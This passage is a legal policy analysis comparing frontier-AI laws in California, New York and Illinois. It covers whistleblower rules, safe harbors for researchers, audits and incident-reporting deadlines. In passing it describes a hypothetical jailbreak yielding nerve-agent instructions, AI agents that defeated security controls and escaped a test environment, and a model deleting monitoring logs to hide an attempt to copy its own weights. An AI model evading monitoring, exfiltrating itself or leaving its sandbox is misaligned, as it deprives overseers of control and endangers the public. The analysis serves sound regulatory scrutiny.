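Covered employees can report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Cal OES is not on the list, although it receives the developer's own incident reports. LawAI notes that employees can still report violations to Cal OES under the general law, because it is a government agency. Neither the list nor the general law explicitly protects an employee who goes to a journalist, even in an emergency.

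Employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, existing law requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review of the call. LawAI's objection that the official channels don't guarantee confidentiality is therefore not quite right for the hotline.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

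Anonymity may be hard to maintain when only a few people know about a problem, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify the person who reported it. LawAI also found a gap between the standard for using the internal channel and the standard for protection from retaliation. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a danger or violation. Someone who honestly reported a weak suspicion could therefore have no claim under the new rules if the company identified and fired them.

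The rules are more generous to employees once a case reaches court. Suppose a company fires a safety engineer three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General. She has to show that her letter more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. She can ask for a temporary court order against the retaliation, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

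LawAI puts the state's maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for failing to report an incident. The threat of a lawsuit is likely to matter far more to a large frontier developer.

### How legislators narrowed the coverage

Earlier drafts protected far more people. A San Francisco Public Press investigation published in December 2025 found that any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could have qualified for protection. The working group had also recommended covering contractors and third parties. Between 2 and 5 September, legislators replaced the earlier wording with the narrower definition of a covered employee. The Assembly committee's staff listed removing contractors among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

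Excluding contractors is a serious omission because AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in models. Under the enacted law, an employee and a contractor could run the same tests, but only the employee could safely take the results to the Attorney General. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights, but is critical overall.

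The Public Press overstated one of its criticisms when it reported that three of the four types of problem employees can report must already have caused injury or death. Those four types define a critical safety incident, a term the whistleblower chapter uses to determine who is a covered employee, not what that employee may disclose. Covered employees can disclose a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the protection applied before or after harm occurred, he thought it was both. He was essentially correct, as long as the danger is catastrophic or the company has broken the law.

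Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower coverage as a compromise. He told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their companies. He also said the sponsors took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid disputes started by whistleblowers.

SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and to people inside the company, not to the press, and covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. These limits make the concern about trade secrets less persuasive. Contractors who test models already know many of the same secrets as employees. Letting them report to the Attorney General would have added some risk of unfounded complaints, but little risk of publicity.

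Wiener said the law protects people who report unsafe practices even when those practices are legal, which he called "a very bold new step". This was new for most private employees in California, but the Public Press found that federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws already protected reports of safety hazards, including those from contractors. California's health care law also covers patients. Wiener's office declined to tell the newspaper who had requested the September changes.

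A bill in Congress would protect some of the people California left out. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, the bill would protect employees and independent contractors at any company who report violations of federal law involving AI. The bill would not protect a contractor who reported only a violation of SB 53.

### Employees in New York

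The RAISE bill originally had its own whistleblower protections. The version the New York State Senate printed in March 2025 covered employees, corporate officers, and any contractors or unpaid advisors who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could have warned the developer or the Attorney General about a substantial risk even if the developer was obeying the law. A court could have ordered a developer that retaliated to pay the affected person up to $10,000 per violation.

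Legislators removed the RAISE Act's whole whistleblower protection section before passing the bill in June 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not restore it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists whistleblower protection among the provisions that were in earlier drafts but not in the final act.

New York's general whistleblower law protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that the law extends to contractors and can apply to a danger to a single person. A contractor who found a serious danger might therefore be better protected in New York than in California, even though only California wrote whistleblower rules into its AI law. But New York has no equivalent of SB 53's anonymous internal channel, and its general law won't help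 the many AI workers whose jobs fall under California law.

### Outside researchers

Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act includes the safe harbor that the working group endorsed. A developer can still suspend the accounts of people who test its models in good faith, or sue them. Researchers also have no right to access a model before or after release. Developers have no duty to accept reports of flaws, answer them or pass them on to other companies.

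The final RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York from its requirements when they do academic research on AI. This helps a university that trains its own large model, but it doesn't protect a professor who loses access to a commercial chatbot after testing it.

Neither bill seems to have protected independent researchers at any stage. The March 2025, June 2025 and final versions of the New York bill contain no safe harbor, and none appears in the California committee's long list of provisions removed from SB 53 between July and September. New York's March draft came closest, since it would have protected contractors and unpaid advisors who assessed a model on the developer's behalf, but not independent researchers.

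### Could the contact mechanism receive flaw reports?

Researchers might be able to report problems through a contact channel that SB 53 requires. Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, its transparency report must include "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer" (a natural person is a human being, not a company or other legal entity). The final RAISE Act has the same requirement.

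A researcher could use this mechanism to report a jailbreak, but an ordinary customer-service form would probably satisfy the law. The developer doesn't have to send messages to its security staff, keep them confidential or respond by any deadline. A researcher could argue that an address nobody monitors doesn't enable communication, but that would be harder to argue if the company sent automated replies. The requirement also applies only once a model is released, so it doesn't cover a model the company is still using internally.

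New York's RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer to give DFS the names and details of three contacts responsible for receiving inquiries from the government. DFS must leave these details out of the list of registered developers it publishes. A similar rule for flaw reports would have given researchers someone to write to. DFS might be able to create one, since it can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, but the act doesn't require it to.

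A large frontier developer could also make its own flaw-reporting process binding by including it in its published framework, which it must follow. If the developer promised there to investigate every outside report of a jailbreak within a week, the Attorney General could seek a penalty if it failed to do so. However, neither law requires such a promise, and the threat of a penalty gives companies a reason not to make one.

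### A tester with a dangerous jailbreak

Suppose that in February 2027, when both laws are in force, an independent tester finds a prompt that makes a frontier model give expert instructions for producing a nerve agent. The instructions aren't available elsewhere, and nobody has used them.

The tester would sensibly start with the developer, using the contact mechanism if there is no dedicated address for reporting flaws. Both laws allow the developer to fix the problem, ignore the message, or close the tester's account for asking about chemical weapons.

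The tester could also use the Cal OES portal or its New York equivalent. But the tester would have to explain on the form why the event is a critical safety incident, and a jailbreak that has harmed nobody usually won't qualify, so officials might well set the report aside.

Sending the full prompt to the state could also be risky, because both laws exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public records disclosure, but perhaps not reports of a mere flaw. Another exemption might well apply, but the tester would be wise to describe the jailbreak in general terms and offer the details separately.

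Anyone with information about a possible violation, not only an employee, can call the California Attorney General's hotline. A jailbreak alone doesn't violate SB 53. But suppose the developer had read the tester's warning and then announced that its model could not help anyone make a chemical weapon. The tester would have evidence of a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the developer could hardly claim to have made it in good faith. Even then, the tester would have no protection against losing their account.

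The tester could warn other developers by writing to each of them, or by using a voluntary tool such as FLARE-AI to reach those that accept its reports.

If a safety engineer at the developer found the same prompt, they would have much stronger legal protection. Expert help with a chemical weapon can be a catastrophic risk, so the engineer could report the prompt directly to the Attorney General and sue if the company retaliated.

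If someone later used the prompt in an attack that killed 60 people, the developer would have to report the attack to both states. But the four items required in a report don't include earlier warnings, so neither office would necessarily learn that the tester had told the company about the jailbreak months earlier.

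## What became of the proposals for third-party evaluation and audits?

Neither California nor New York protected outside testers. Lawmakers could also involve outsiders by requiring developers to hire them, and SB 53 contained such a requirement for about seven weeks in the summer of 2025. Illinois has since enacted a similar requirement, and California officials have proposed going further.

### The audit clause of July 2025

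The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audit rule at its hearing on 16 July 2025, with Wiener's agreement. The rule would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol, which the enacted law calls a frontier AI framework, and identified any parts of the protocol too unclear to check.

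Having auditors report unclear passages could have been quite useful. Suppose a company promised in its protocol to test "at appropriate intervals" whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, and it ran one test that year. An auditor couldn't say whether the company had kept its promise, but could report that the promise was too vague to check.

Developers would have had to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Each auditor would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of foundation models. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary, while the developer kept the full report for five years. The public would have learned little, because the summaries would have been exempt from public records requests and the Attorney General's yearly report would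 have covered them only in anonymized form.

The committee's staff compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. They noted that the working group had called for third-party evaluation, which the bill did not yet provide for. They also used one of the group's historical examples, the energy industry, whose internal research had predicted serious long-term harm. Independent checks might have given policymakers that evidence sooner. The staff knew that commenters on the group's draft had called the field immature, so they chose 2030 to give auditors about four years to prepare.

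The clause followed the group's advice only in part. Bommasani and colleagues valued third-party evaluators partly because they had no commercial ties to the developer, but an auditor hired by the developer would have had such a tie. The audit would also have examined the company's conduct rather than the model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). A developer with a weak protocol could therefore have passed every audit and still released a dangerous model.

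### Why legislators removed it

Legislators had removed the audit clause by 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The committee's staff acknowledged that the clause had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but they didn't say who had objected to it or why.

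The committee quoted a July letter from CalChamber and its allies about an earlier version of the bill, which had no audit clause, and excerpts from their September letter that don't mention audits. But the groups had explained their view of auditing when they opposed AB 1405, a separate bill by Bauer-Kahan that would have created a public list of AI auditors. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits.

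The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) offers this letter as a possible explanation for why California had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI by July 2026, even though legislators had written such requirements into several other bills, including ones on companion chatbots and health care. The shortage of auditors is therefore the most likely reason for the change to SB 53, though nobody seems to have given that reason publicly at the time.

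### What SB 53 still requires

Only the two disclosure duties on large frontier developers remained. These developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to mitigate them, and must summarize in each transparency report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can include the summary in its system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

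These duties are much weaker than the ones in the July draft.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for using third parties | Extent and method | General approach |
| Whether outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments | Required | Not required |
| Third parties' role in assessing a new model | Results of any assessment by a contractor | Extent of involvement |
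| Access before release | Time and extent | Not required |
| Whether the third party was independent | Required | Not required |
| Limits on the assessment or on what the third party could disclose | Required | Not required |

Under the enacted law, a developer could probably satisfy the duty with a sentence in its system card such as "An outside firm tested the model for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks before release." If the firm had only six days with the model and its contract barred it from publishing anything without permission, the July draft would have made the developer disclose those facts too, and readers might then trust the test far less.

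A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently just say so. The committee's staff described the law as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess risks, without setting any standard. But a developer would be bound by any promise of outside testing in its framework, so a cautious company might promise less than it does.

The July draft would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop an outside testing firm from warning the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped this protection for outside auditors and testers in September, when they removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower rules.

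SB 53's opening findings also leave out third-party evaluation. The working group's sixth principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency. The matching finding in the enacted law, which AGORA reproduces, lists only whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing.

The phrase was already missing from the 8 July version, before the committee added the audit clause, so the September negotiations didn't remove it. That version protected whistleblowers and made developers publish information but didn't require outside evaluation, so the drafters may have matched the finding to the bill. The committee didn't restore the phrase when it added the audit clause. The omission has little legal effect, since a finding doesn't oblige a developer to do anything, but it makes the law look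 closer to the group's advice than it is.

### New York's audit duty

New York's RAISE bill originally would also have required large developers to undergo independent audits of their compliance with the act. In July 2025, the staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this requirement "arguably the most significant difference" between the two states' bills.

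But the staff seem to have read an old version of the bill. They linked to an early print, and in the same comparison they credited the bill with whistleblower protections that New York's legislators had removed before passing it in June. The legislators seem to have removed the audits in the same revision. If so, California's committee cited New York's example in support of audits a month after New York had dropped them.

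The final RAISE text of 2026 does not require audits either. Like SB 53, it lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators but requires them to describe their approach.

### Standards for auditors in California

California returned to the subject in 2026 with two bills on auditors, which Newsom signed on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for the state to designate "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with enough technical expertise to review AI systems for safety risks and recommend improvements. AB 1405 creates the registry of auditors that Bauer-Kahan had proposed the year before.

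Under the 2025 version of SB 813, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes it, a developer could have had its model certified by a private body that the Attorney General had designated. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model was not liable for harm the model caused, unless the other side proved otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it could also have protected them when the certifier was wrong. The July 2026 draft treated an audit only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

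That draft also proposed two levels of standards. At the minimum level, an audit of a frontier developer might check whether the company had published a framework and followed it, as SB 53 requires. An audit at the advanced level would examine the AI system in operation and assess whether its risks were acceptable given its purpose and foreseeable misuse. Only the advanced level comes close to what the working group meant by evaluation, and the draft reserved it mainly for the verification organizations.

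Under the draft, a new seven-member commission would write these standards. CalChamber objected that seven people couldn't have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI. The commission seems to have been dropped, since Newsom later told the state's Government Operations Agency to develop the criteria for verification organizations.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The registration rule shouldn't affect a researcher who tests a public chatbot for jailbreaks, since the researcher examines the model's answers and not the company's controls.

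To keep auditors honest, the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have barred them from having any financial interest in the company beyond the audit fee and from taking a job there for 12 months afterward. It would also have required them to publish their procedures and keep their records for at least ten years, and allowed anyone to report misconduct to the state. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two enacted laws as a framework for independent verification and a state registry. The laws set rules for people who assess AI, but neither requires frontier developers to hire them.

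The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing, and rules specific to California might conflict with them. OpenAI supported both.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Otherwise it largely mirrors California's SB 53. The table compares the audit rule California dropped with the Illinois rule, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it shortly before Pritzker signed the bill.

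| | California's July 2025 clause | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2030 | 2028 |
| Annual revenue above which it applies | $100 million | $500 million |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the developer's own protocol, and the protocol's clarity | Compliance with the law, and the developer's internal controls |
| What state officials can see | High-level summary | Full audit report |
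| What the public can see | Anonymized information at most | High-level summary on the developer's website |

Illinois also makes auditors explain their methods, name the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest. A reader can't judge an audit without some of this information, although the law requires it only in the full report.

California may also benefit from the Illinois audits. Large developers that must comply in both states will probably use much the same framework in each, so an Illinois audit of that framework would cover much of what SB 53 requires. California's Attorney General could read the published summary and would have good reason to investigate if it showed that the company had ignored its framework. The summary's usefulness would depend on how much detail the company included.

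### Were there too few auditors?

Both sides in California agreed that AI auditing was immature, but they disagreed over whether to wait. The Business Software Alliance told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that the field lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. TechEquity Action, which supported AB 1405, also called it a relatively new field that needed structure and standards.

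The shortage of auditors is a weaker argument against SB 53's audits than against those in some other bills. The Business Software Alliance was particularly worried about AB 1018, which would have required audits of automated systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a service. Many companies build such systems, but SB 53's clause would have covered only those that had trained a model above the computing threshold and had over $100 million in revenue. If there were 15 of them, the state would have needed 15 audits a year, and one auditing firm could have done several.

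How much the lack of standards matters depends on what an auditor has to check. Experts have no settled way to measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so two good evaluators might reach different conclusions. But an auditor doesn't need such a measure to check whether a company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results, and California's clause required little more than that.

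The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, took a similar view of standards in a 2024 report that the Senate committee quoted. The agency noted that audits were already under way while standards were still developing, and said that evaluators without agreed standards should show their work so that others could evaluate them too.

The delay until 2030 also addressed much of the objection. A fixed date would have created demand for auditors, and legislators could have postponed it if too few had appeared. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the same committee that people tend to move into new markets to fill a gap, though it thought the state should help them. Firms have little reason to train auditors for work that nobody has to buy, so deleting the clause removed much of the incentive for the market to grow.

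The industry groups had a stronger point about accountability. A clean report from an inexperienced auditor could reassure the public about a company that deserved closer scrutiny, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 was meant to address some of these problems, yet several of the groups that complained about the lack of rules also opposed the bill. They may sincerely have preferred national standards, but waiting for them would have meant going without audits for an unknown number of years.

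Some developers have changed their minds. In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted time to work out the standards. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and compared frontier models to airplanes.

Anthropic published a proposed framework alongside Amodei's essay. Under it, independent evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and would publish their own reviews. Their pay could come from the government or a pooled fund, so that they didn't depend on any one developer. This proposal is closer to the working group's idea of independence than either California's clause or the Illinois law.

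Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly supported the Illinois bill. To comply, they will have to find qualified auditors by 2028, so their support suggests they think they can find them.

### The proposal for mandatory oversight

Newsom took a similar step nine days after signing the two auditing bills. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies. It directs the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. It also sets a 1 December 2027 deadline for what appears to be the auditor registry, 13 months earlier than AB 1405 requires.

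The order gave the agency until 16 November to advise on changes to the law, including whether California should:

- place verification organizations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers to conduct periodic audits and evaluations;
- require independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would keep checking.

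Newsom's office published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set mandatory baseline standards for every AI company. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

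These recommendations would fix the main weakness of the July 2025 clause, which let a company pass by keeping the promises in a weak protocol. The company would instead have to meet the state's standards, and evaluators would test the model as well as review the paperwork. Legislators would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

The shortage of auditors would matter much more under this plan. Testing models throughout their development takes more people, with rarer skills, than a yearly compliance check. It also requires standards for judging danger, which a compliance audit can do without. California could reasonably begin with audits like those in Illinois and add model testing as standards improve.

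Even then, the evaluators would be a few organizations chosen by the state. The working group had also wanted to draw on thousands of independent testers, but Newsom's order did not tell the agency to consider a safe harbor for them.

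## How does New York's RAISE Act compare?

The final RAISE Act requires developers to report the same four kinds of incident as SB 53, but within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also gives the office that receives the reports general rulemaking power, which Cal OES lacks. The bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring developers to report many dangerous events before anyone got hurt.

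### The incident rule in the June 2025 bill

The June bill (S6953B in the Senate and A6453B in the Assembly) required reports of "safety incidents". According to the New York State Senate's print of the bill, a known case of "critical harm" was a safety incident. So were four other kinds of event, if they showed that critical harm had become more likely:

- a frontier model did something on its own that no user had requested;
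- someone stole, maliciously used or gained unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escaped or were accidentally released;
- a technical or administrative control failed critically;
- someone used a frontier model without authorization.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

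Any of the four listed events was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if it harmed no one. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could give expert help with biological weapons, the developer would very likely have had to report the theft at once. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified too, since OpenAI's models left their test environment without being asked and the attack showed what they could do unsupervised.

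The bill did not specify how much the risk had to increase or what made evidence "demonstrable". A coding assistant that deleted a customer's files without being asked would have fit the first item on the list, but its developer could have argued that the loss of a few files did not show any increase in the risk of 100 deaths.

Developers would have had to report incidents to both the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. They would have had 72 hours from learning of the incident, or of facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one had occurred, with no shorter deadline for emergencies. The report would have needed only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short description.

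The June bill required only large developers to report, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some of their smaller models. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called knowledge distillation. The bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if its computing cost more than $5 million. The final text has no such rule, so a distilled model counts only if it exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations.

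### What the governor wanted and what the sponsors kept

Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. This was a fair criticism of the bill's definition of a safety incident. But California's wording is hardly more precise about risk, since its test is whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Adopting California's wording made New York's rule clearer mainly by requiring actual harm in the other three categories.

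Hochul's proposal to substitute California's text would also have extended the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days and required a report only if an incident had definitely taken place. Route Fifty describes an apparent stalemate, in which the governor treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators could not accept so much weakening of the bill. Legislative leaders eventually got the 72-hour deadline restored, along with the duty to report on a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

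The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented the law as a victory over technology lobbyists and venture capitalists. Their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists both provisions among the law's strengths, along with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. That maximum is three times California's but a tenth of the $30 million in the June bill.

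The sponsors gave up more than they kept. They lost the June definition of a safety incident, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General's power under the act to seek court orders, not just fines. They kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now applies to far fewer events.

### The final rule

The chapter amendment (S8828 and A9449), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident. Weight theft and loss of control therefore count only if they injure or kill someone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws also define catastrophic risk the same way.

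The final text is broader than the June bill in one respect, because it requires every frontier developer to report incidents, regardless of revenue or spending. As in California, an incident at a customer's business can be reportable.

Sources describe the 72-hour deadline differently. According to CIO Dive, the period starts when the developer learns that an incident occurred. In Hochul's memorandum, which Berman and Oberfield quote, it starts when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that one occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) refers to a standard of reasonable belief.

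Section 1422 of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) requires a developer to report within 72 hours of either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The better reading of "or" is that the developer must meet whichever deadline comes first. A developer might claim that it can choose the later one, but then the reasonable-belief deadline would almost never matter, because a developer will nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a final determination.

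The reasonable-belief test also seems objective. The clock starts when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if its managers haven't yet reached that conclusion. The statute doesn't specify who has to know those facts, so a company might dispute whether the clock starts when an engineer discovers them or only when a manager hears about them.

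New York has the same 24-hour emergency rule as California, and neither state's rule covers a planned attack with stolen model weights unless the theft has already led to an injury.

### The office within DFS

New York's reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay the office's costs in proportional shares, so reports are less likely to go unread for lack of money.

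Large frontier developers must register by filing a disclosure statement, and must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information or the model's ownership changes. Besides contacts and addresses, a privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. But the specific fine for failing to register is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. The Attorney General might be able to seek a larger penalty, since the law also penalizes failure to send a required document.

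DIGIT has more control than Cal OES over the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. In California, a developer can choose a reasonable alternative to the three-month schedule and inform Cal OES, whereas in New York, DIGIT has to agree to the alternative. DIGIT may also send these summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

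Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would take advantage of the office's placement in DFS. New York exempts the reports from its own public records law, but that exemption wouldn't bind another state, so officials would need to settle how the receiving state would protect the reports.

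From 1 January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized totals for the incidents it has reviewed, any other relevant safety information and any changes it recommends to the act. The act doesn't explicitly require the office to publish the report. SB 53 doesn't call for recommendations from Cal OES, so New York has a better chance of learning from its officials that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

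Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's main penalties, and only a large frontier developer can be liable for them. Under the June bill, a start-up that had spent $150 million on computing but had almost no revenue could have been fined up to $10 million for concealing an incident. Under the final text, it must still report incidents but does not face that fine. The act exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium.

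The table compares the two laws in their final form.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient of reports | Cal OES | DIGIT, within DFS |
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Reportable events | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
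| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Rulemaking on incident reports | Only to designate federal substitutes | General power to implement the act, and to consider further reporting requirements |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers, at least every two years |
| First annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
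| Who can face that penalty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

### One incident on two calendars

Suppose a company discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 (day 0) that its model has deleted entries from a monitoring log during routine work. By Friday 5 February (day 4), the company has determined that the model was hiding an attempt to copy its own weights, and that this was a critical safety incident.

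California's deadline is 15 days from discovery, so the company can report as late as Tuesday 16 February. New York's deadline depends on when the company had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

| Facts support a reasonable belief on | Last day to report in New York | Last day to report in California |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February (day 0) | Thursday 4 February (day 3) | Tuesday 16 February (day 15) |
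| Tuesday 2 February (day 1) | Friday 5 February (day 4) | Tuesday 16 February (day 15) |
| Friday 5 February (day 4) | Monday 8 February (day 7) | Tuesday 16 February (day 15) |

The missing entries alone probably wouldn't be enough, because a software fault could explain them. If engineers recovered the entries at 10 a.m. on Tuesday and saw the attempt to copy the weights, the company would have to report by 10 a.m. on Friday, perhaps before it had decided whether the incident qualified.

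If the deadline ran only from a determination, as Hochul's memorandum described it, the company would have until Monday 8 February in every case. It could also gain more time by putting off the determination. The reasonable-belief test, which the sponsors kept, prevents the company from gaining time this way.

The company might argue that under California's law it didn't discover a *critical safety incident* until Friday, when it decided that the event was one. That would move the deadline to 20 February. Counting from Monday is safer, because SB 53 doesn't give developers a separate period to decide whether an event qualifies.

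### Does a shorter deadline produce better information?

CalChamber and its allies objected that a company might not know all the facts within California's 15-day deadline. The objection is stronger against New York's 72-hour deadline. But New York doesn't expect a complete account, since its form requires only the same four items as California's.

In New York, as in California, a developer that learns more after reporting an incident "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. The company in the example could tell New York on Friday that its model seemed to have deleted log entries to hide an attempt to copy its weights. If it learned a week later that the attempt had succeeded, it could leave the report as it was. California might receive a single, later report that included the successful copying, and so be better informed about the same incident.

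The reasonable-belief test can give New York information that California would never get. Suppose an attacker uses a model to injure someone, and the evidence suggests that the model was one stolen from a company, but the company never proves it. The company could argue in California that it had never discovered a critical safety incident, but in New York it would have to report its suspicion if the facts made it reasonable. Some of these reports would be false alarms, but there shouldn't be many because the definition is narrow.

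Earlier reports also help only if someone can act on them. If a dangerous model is still operating, getting the report 12 days sooner could make a great difference. But neither law sets up a way to warn other developers.

The definition of an incident affects when a report is due far more than the number of days allowed does. In the earlier example of stolen weights, the developer learned of the theft on 5 March and of the resulting injury on 2 May. California would require a report by 17 May, and New York's final text would require one by 5 May. If the theft had shown an increased risk of critical harm, the June bill would have required a report by 8 March, ten weeks before California's deadline and before the injury on 20 April.

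A company that operates in both states may well report to both at once, since it has little reason to withhold information from Cal OES that it has already given New York. California could therefore benefit from New York's deadline without changing its own.

### Could New York widen the duty by regulation?

Cal OES can't add to the kinds of incident that developers must report, but New York's office might be able to. Section 1429 authorizes the office to adopt rules to implement the act (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that doing so would promote safety and transparency.

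Section 1429 gives three examples: information following a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office. The first would let the office require a follow-up report after, say, 30 days, which would fix the most obvious weakness of the 72-hour rule. The office could probably also ask for the model's name and version, the number of people hurt, and what the developer had done to prevent a recurrence.

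It is less clear whether the office could require reports of theft of model weights that hasn't injured anyone. The statute defines "critical safety incident," and an agency can't change that definition. But the office could require a separate report for serious security breaches. The list of examples is explicitly not exhaustive, and an early warning of stolen weights would clearly promote safety.

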